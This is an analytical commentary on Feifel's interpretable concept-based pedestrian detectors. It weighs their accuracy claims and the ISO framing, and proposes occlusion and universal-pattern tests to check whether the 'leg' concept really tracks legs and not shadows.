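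Feifel's interpretable methods appear to lose little or no accuracy. His English abstract describes their performance as state-of-the-art, while the German abstract calls their detection quality competitive, which leaves room for a slight loss. He develops the methods step by step from baselines that predict each pedestrian's centre, size and a small correction to the position. Comparing the methods with these baselines is a sensible way to measure any loss, because comparing unrelated detectors would mix the effect of the concepts with that of other design choices.

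Feifel counts a lack of interpretability among the functional insufficiencies that can lead to failures. This stretches ISO's definition, under which a limitation counts only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse. Opacity alone would not make a detector hazardous if it never missed a pedestrian. Interpretability is easier to defend as a way to find insufficiencies that would otherwise stay hidden.

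A more serious objection is that a concept's name may not describe what the network computes. The loss rewards the network for giving legs a representation close to the "leg" vector, but it does not necessarily control which pixels produce it. Legs in street scenes often cast a shadow. A network that responded to the shadow could place most legs correctly in the latent space, and a similarity of 0.98 would look like evidence that it had recognised a leg. A network trained on synthetic images could also learn a peculiarity of how the software draws legs. Feifel's success on real scenes makes a purely synthetic cue less likely, but it does not rule out reliance on shadows, which real legs also cast.

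Removal tests can check this more precisely on a concept-based detector than on an ordinary one. The developer covers the legs in real photographs, leaves the shadows and pavement visible, and measures the change in both the "leg" similarity and the final detection. If the similarity stays high, the detector is recognising legs partly by their surroundings, although it may also be inferring them from the visible torso. A second test with the torso covered would show whether it is.

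Universal patterns could then suggest what else to cover. The developer would use several sets of photographs to compute a pattern that raises the "leg" similarity on empty roads. If the pattern showed dark patches on the ground, the developer would have reason to remove the shadows next. The search would still be an imperfect guide to what the detector relies on, but it would concern one named concept instead of everything that makes the detector report a pedestrian.
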